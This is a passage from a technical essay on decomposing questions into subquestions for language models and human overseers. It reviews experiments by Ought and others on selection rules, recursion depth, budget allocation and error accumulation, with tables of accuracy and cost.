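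The "no expansion" row is too easy to beat because it leaves the budget unused. A fairer baseline lets the model use the same budget on the whole question, either by thinking for longer or by answering several times and taking a vote. Many published comparisons omit this baseline.

A test with few questions can't reliably detect a small difference between selection rules. A designer would need about 3,600 questions for each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the 2.5-point gap between random choice and largest gain. Running both rules on the same questions lowers that number, but several of the experiments below used only 20 to 150 questions.

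A test should report human calls, model calls and accuracy in separate columns, and even the number of model calls can leave out large differences in time and tokens. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, DeepSeek v3.2 took 3.6 seconds on average to find a hidden number without recursion. One level of recursion took 89 seconds and 25,200 tokens, and two levels took 345 seconds but only 20,100 tokens. Judged by tokens alone, two levels would look more efficient than one, even though they took almost four times as long. None of the language-model experiments below had a person answering subquestions, so they give no direct evidence about human labour.

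### How errors add up

As in the 121-question tree, small errors add up. If the top answer needs all 64 answers at the bottom of a tree to be right, and each is independently right 99% of the time, the top answer is right only 53% of the time (0.99^64), even with no mistakes in combining them. If every question splits in two, the tree has 63 combining steps. If each of those also goes right 99% of the time, the top answer is right only 28% of the time (0.99^127).

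More expansion can make answers worse. Suppose the direct answer to a subquestion is right 95% of the time. Splitting it into two parts that both have to be right helps only if each part is right more than 97.5% of the time. With eight parts, each has to be right more than 99.4% of the time.

The combining step can also raise accuracy by catching errors. H might notice that an estimate of yearly maintenance is larger than the whole construction budget and ask again. If H catches and corrects half of the wrong answers at the bottom, the 53% rises to 73%, and correcting nine in ten raises it to 94%.

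*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 finding that language models got about 40% of questions wrong even when they had answered every subquestion correctly. Those models are old, but the measurement is worth repeating on any new system, because no rule for choosing subquestions can fix a model's failure to combine the answers correctly.

Asking the same subquestion several times is another way to catch errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into about a million steps. At each step the system keeps asking until one answer leads the others by a set number of votes, and it discards outputs whose form suggests a mistake. Using this voting rule for the 64 answers above, with a required lead of two votes, takes about 131 calls instead of 64 and raises the 53% to 99%.

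That figure again depends on independent errors. If all copies of the model share one error in ten, the result is 93%, and if they share half, it is 72%. The puzzle also suits the method unusually well, because each step has one right answer and the next call can receive the complete position of the disks. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, point out that over a million steps, the chance of losing information in each handover must also be about one in a million or less. Notes on the risks of a transit design will lose information more often than that, even over a few handovers.

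### Ought's experiments

Ought began by testing decomposition with people. In its relay experiments, programmers took short turns working on Project Euler problems, which are math puzzles solved by writing programs. Each person started from the notes and code that earlier people had left. A relay is a chain, so nobody had to choose between branches, but it tests whether a person with little context can make useful progress and pass it on, which every question tree relies on. The natural comparison is one person with the same total working time.

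Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) came closer to a tree. The experimenters wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the other steps. This exposed some false claims, because their arguments contained an implausible step. However, participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method unreliable even for arguments with a few steps. For example, if each judge wrongly rejects a valid step 10% of the time, a sound argument with five steps passes only 59% of the time.

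By 2023 Ought had moved from people to language models. *Iterated Decomposition* describes a method in which a developer starts with a simple program of model calls, compares its answers with an answer key, finds the call that went wrong, and splits or improves it. The developer acts as the selection rule, choosing what to expand based on actual failures.

Reppert and colleagues tried this on questions about scientific papers. The starting program picked the single most relevant paragraph and answered from it.

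| Task | Answers tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants follow the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The gains are large, but the final programs asked the model about every paragraph, while the starting program answered from a single paragraph. Nobody tested how well another method would do with the extra calls. On the first task, a simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94% without a language model.

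Reppert and colleagues also used a perfect chooser, which gave the original answering step exactly the right paragraphs. On the question about following the treatment, accuracy rose from 53% to 77%. Better selection could therefore gain up to 24 points, and the remaining 23 points of error came from the answering step. A developer can use this split to decide which step to work on next.

Some added steps barely helped or did harm. For the placebo question, the program examined each group in the trial as well as each paragraph, but almost all the improvement came from the paragraphs. A further step that pruned the selected paragraphs lowered accuracy on the treatment question from 61% to 54%. Plausible subquestions can have either problem, and the only way to find out is to remove them one at a time and measure accuracy again.

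### More subquestions and wider trees

Long, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reward-guided Tree Search*, varied the number of subquestions directly. Their system answers questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. It splits the question into subquestions that guide a search for useful chains of facts.

Splitting helped considerably compared with using the original question alone. Three subquestions gave the best results on both sets of test questions, and more brought no further improvement. Long and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of key points in a question that can be separated. Three probably reflects the kind of question they used, so a designer should measure the best number for each kind.

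Widening the search tree had a similar effect. Scores rose at first, then levelled off, and on one set of questions they fell when the width went from seven branches to nine. The extra branches brought in irrelevant facts, which misled the model when it wrote the final answer.

A stopping rule helped more. After each expansion, the system prompts the model to judge whether the facts found so far are enough to answer the question, and stops exploring that branch if they are. With the same number of search rounds and the same width, this raised accuracy by 7.4 points on one set and 9.8 on another. The searches being compared don't use quite the same number of model calls, because the check adds some and stopping saves some. By Long and colleagues' formula, a full search of 24 rounds with seven branches takes 336 calls for one question.

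### Letting the model divide the budget

Instead of using these rules, a designer might give a capable model the list of subquestions and the total budget and let it decide how to spend it. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, using exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems. The model could see how many points each problem was worth and had one budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. It could work in any order and skip problems.

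The seven models mostly worked through the list from the top. In exams with 20 problems, the correlation between a problem's position and the tokens it received was −0.48, so later problems tended to get fewer. The correlation between a problem's points and its tokens was only 0.11. Among the five models that Fan and colleagues ran themselves, the share of problems that got substantial work fell from 80% in the shortest exams to 40% in the longest.

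Telling the models to plan raised that 40% to 54% and spread their work more evenly, but they still didn't direct it to the problems worth the most points. For the same five models, the correlation between points and tokens fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

Fan and colleagues also built something close to a perfect chooser. They first let each model solve every problem separately with a large budget, then ranked the problems by

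points / tokens the model needed,

with a value of zero for any problem it still got wrong. In one set of ten-problem exams, the problems that models chose to work on overlapped with the best ones on this ranking by 59%, exactly what chance would give. They overlapped with the earliest problems on the list by 76%. About a third of all tokens went to problems that the same model had failed even with the large budget.

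The models' own division of the budget scored 2.6 points higher than an even split with 5 problems, 0.4 points lower with 10, and 5.0 points lower with 20. Part of that loss may have come from other problems in the prompt distracting the model, since the even split gave each problem its own prompt.

For a question tree, it seems safer to have a program outside the model set the budgets. If the model has to set them, the order in which the subquestions are listed matters. When Fan and colleagues made the easiest problems worth the most points, two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower with the hardest problems listed first than with the easiest first. A designer who can estimate each subquestion's value should list the most valuable ones first.

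### Splitting and not splitting at equal cost

The most direct test of decomposition gives the same budget to a model that splits the question and to one that doesn't. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, did this with four models and two sets of questions that require several facts. They capped the tokens available for reasoning and compared one model working alone with several ways of dividing the work. Average accuracy was:

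| Reasoning tokens allowed | One model alone | Steps in sequence | Subtasks in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% |

Splitting did better only with a cap of 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning by either method. The models didn't always reach the caps. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about twice as much reasoning when it split the question, but splitting still did worse.

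Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory. The subanswers that reach the top are computed from the material the single model already has, so they can't contain more information about the right answer than that material does. The argument holds only if the single model makes full use of what it reads. When they replaced 70% of the words in the material with random ones, working in steps became clearly better.

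They always split or never did, but their counts also set a ceiling for a rule that chooses between the two. Each of these models answered the same 1,175 questions with a limit of 1,000 tokens:

| Rule | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Always split | 28.7% | 22.9% |
| Coin toss | 30.9% | 24.4% |
| Never split | 33.1% | 26.0% |
| Perfect chooser | 39.2% | 31.1% |

A perfect rule for choosing when to split would beat never splitting by 5 to 6 points, so choosing well could improve answers even where splitting is worse on average. Some of that gain is luck, because a model that answers the same question twice without splitting will sometimes be right only once, and a perfect rule would pick the correct answer. A designer should calculate the gain from choosing perfectly between two such runs and subtract it from the gain with splitting.

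Anchan and Sen studied a task on which splitting the work should help. A small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, had to keep a running balance through a long list of transactions. In one setup the model did everything in a single growing conversation, and in the other it started a new conversation every five transactions, with a note from the previous stage.

| Transactions | Right without splitting | Right with splitting | Tokens written without splitting | Tokens written with splitting |
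|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% | 806 | 1,611 |
| 50 | 4% | 18% | 2,873 | 4,797 |
| 100 | 0% | 10% | 10,046 | 10,195 |

Splitting and the single conversation wrote close to the same number of tokens only on the longest lists. On those lists, the single conversation read about 2 million tokens because it had to reread everything at each step, while splitting read about 0.2 million.

Splitting did better because the model made more mistakes as the conversation grew. It got 2.7% of steps wrong when the conversation was shorter than 2,000 tokens and 71% when it was longer than 36,000. Splitting keeps each conversation short but risks losing information in each note, so it helps only when it avoids more errors than it adds. Anchan and Sen measured both kinds of error separately and predicted that splitting would start to do better at about 10 transactions, but they didn't test lists short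 enough to check this. For the range of lengths in the table, they predicted the success rates to within 9 points, on a slightly different measure.

The same experiment shows that one mistake can lead to others. Some transactions were fees, calculated as a percentage of the current balance. In the version with splitting, the model got 3 of 55 late fees wrong when it started from the right balance, and 283 of 340 wrong when it started from a wrong one. Starting a fresh conversation did not remove an error already in the note.

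Splitting has less room to improve answers on short tasks. Anchan and Sen also gave the model arithmetic problems preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. It got about 5% of them wrong regardless of the amount of text, so the added text caused no extra errors for splitting to prevent. But with the longest text, the model left out the required answer line a quarter of the time, usually after working out the right number. Counting those responses as failures would make splitting look useful when repeating the instruction might be enough.

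### Recursive language models and agents

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built the system that *Think, But Don't Overthink* later reproduced. It stores a long text as a variable in a programming environment, and the model writes code to search it, cut it up and call other models on the pieces. They varied the depth of recursion from 0, where the model can run code but not call other models, to 3. The results differed sharply between models and tasks, as these two extremes show:

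| Depth | GPT-5, comparing pairs of entries | Average cost | Qwen3-Coder, questions about code | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.9 | $0.69 | 66.0 | $0.18 |
| 1 | 58.0 | $0.33 | 56.0 | $0.92 |
| 2 | 65.5 | $0.33 | 54.0 | $1.88 |
| 3 | 76.0 | $0.39 | 44.0 | $1.65 |

With GPT-5, more depth improved the answers at almost no extra cost, though this task had only 20 questions. On two of the other three tasks, depth beyond one level changed the score by at most two points. With Qwen3-Coder, depth made the answers worse and far more expensive. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the code it wrote, which spread to deeper calls.

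The depth-0 row is a valuable control because without it, all of GPT-5's improvement on the pairs would have been attributed to recursion. GPT-5 scored 0.1 when it only read the text, and more than half of the improvement to 76.0 came from being able to run code, before any recursion.

How a model splits a question can matter more than whether it is allowed to split it. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone, 50.6% as a recursive model, and 65.6% as a recursive model with hints about how to divide the problems. On the mathematics problems, recursion without hints cut its score from 26.0% to 5.6%, while recursion with hints raised it to 32.0%.

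Other results from 2026 also varied by task and model. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) reports that general-purpose methods for dividing work scored below a single agent on two coding benchmarks, where each step tends to depend on the last, but seemed to help on research and everyday office tasks. In *WybeCoder* (2026), a system for writing programs with proofs that they are correct, splitting the goal into subgoals worked better for Gemini 3 but worse for GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models. A rule tuned on one model may not help its successor, which may directly answer questions the old model had to split.

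### Problems that may not split

The alignment researcher John Wentworth raised a more basic objection in *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022), arguing that hard problems often don't divide into parts that people can solve separately. If he is right, no selection rule can make the scheme work, because every rule chooses among subquestions that someone has already written.

Comparing two finished transit designs is fairly easy to split into subquestions, but designing the network is harder to split. The routes determine how many people travel, which determines how many trains the city needs, which affects the cost. The cost then limits the routes. People who each work on one part will keep invalidating each other's answers. Much of the difficulty is seeing how the parts fit together, and whoever splits the question still has to do that.

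Some of the evidence supports Wentworth's objection. Anchan and Sen cite an audit in which GPT-5 had to work out investors' results from long tables of prices. A split designed by an expert raised its score from 57.0 to 96.5 and cost about 16% more. Automated methods gained at most 6.6 points, at two to five times the cost. A good split existed, but it took an expert to find it. The 2018 experiments are not evidence against the objection either, because their designers chose tasks that a short program could always split.

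The main reply is that decomposition needs to help only a little in each round, because distillation keeps the gain and the next round builds on it. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions wrong, and each round of amplification removes a tenth of the remaining errors. After 10 rounds it gets 14% wrong, and after 20 rounds 5%. This also makes Tran and Kiela's result less damaging than it looks, since Christiano and colleagues asked only that ten copies working together do better than one copy alone, and the ten copies use ten times as much compute.

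But the small gain has to occur on hard questions too. If part of a problem can't be split, no round helps with it, and the error rate levels off at the share of questions that depend on such parts. Distillation can also lose as much as amplification gained. And if thinking for longer improves answers more efficiently than splitting does, developers could train on those answers instead. The remaining argument for splitting would then be oversight, because a person can check a small subquestion more easily than a long chain of reasoning.

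Another reply is that the parts needn't be independent. H can ask subquestions one at a time, revise the plan after each answer, and send follow-up questions to the same copy, as strong HCH allows. Finding a good split can itself be a subquestion. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that models with deep recursion can solve far harder problems than a model limited to one context of the same size. But if the depth stays fixed as problems grow, recursion is no more powerful than one model that summarises its own work as it goes. These theorems describe what a perfect system could compute, so they show only that deep trees can be worth having in principle. Wentworth doubts that people or models will find the right splits, and testing that requires hard questions that nobody has split in advance.

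### Signs of a failing rule

A designer can detect many failures from records of ordinary test runs:

- The rule nearly always expands the same branch. It may be reacting to the order of the list, as the models in Fan and colleagues' exams did, or to the length of the answers. Shuffling the subquestions is a quick check, since a sound rule should mostly make the same choices afterwards.
- Confidence doesn't track accuracy. Of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, between 72 and 88 should normally be right. If only 65 are, the rule is accepting answers that it should expand. The check needs repeating for each subject and after each round of training.
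- Expansion breaks about as many answers as it fixes. Accuracy alone can hide this, so a designer should count both. In Tran and Kiela's test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, splitting was right on 72 questions that the single model got wrong, and wrong on 124 that it got right.
- The gain vanishes at equal cost. If a longer direct answer, a vote or a random choice of branches does as well with the same calls, the improvement came from the budget and not from the rule.
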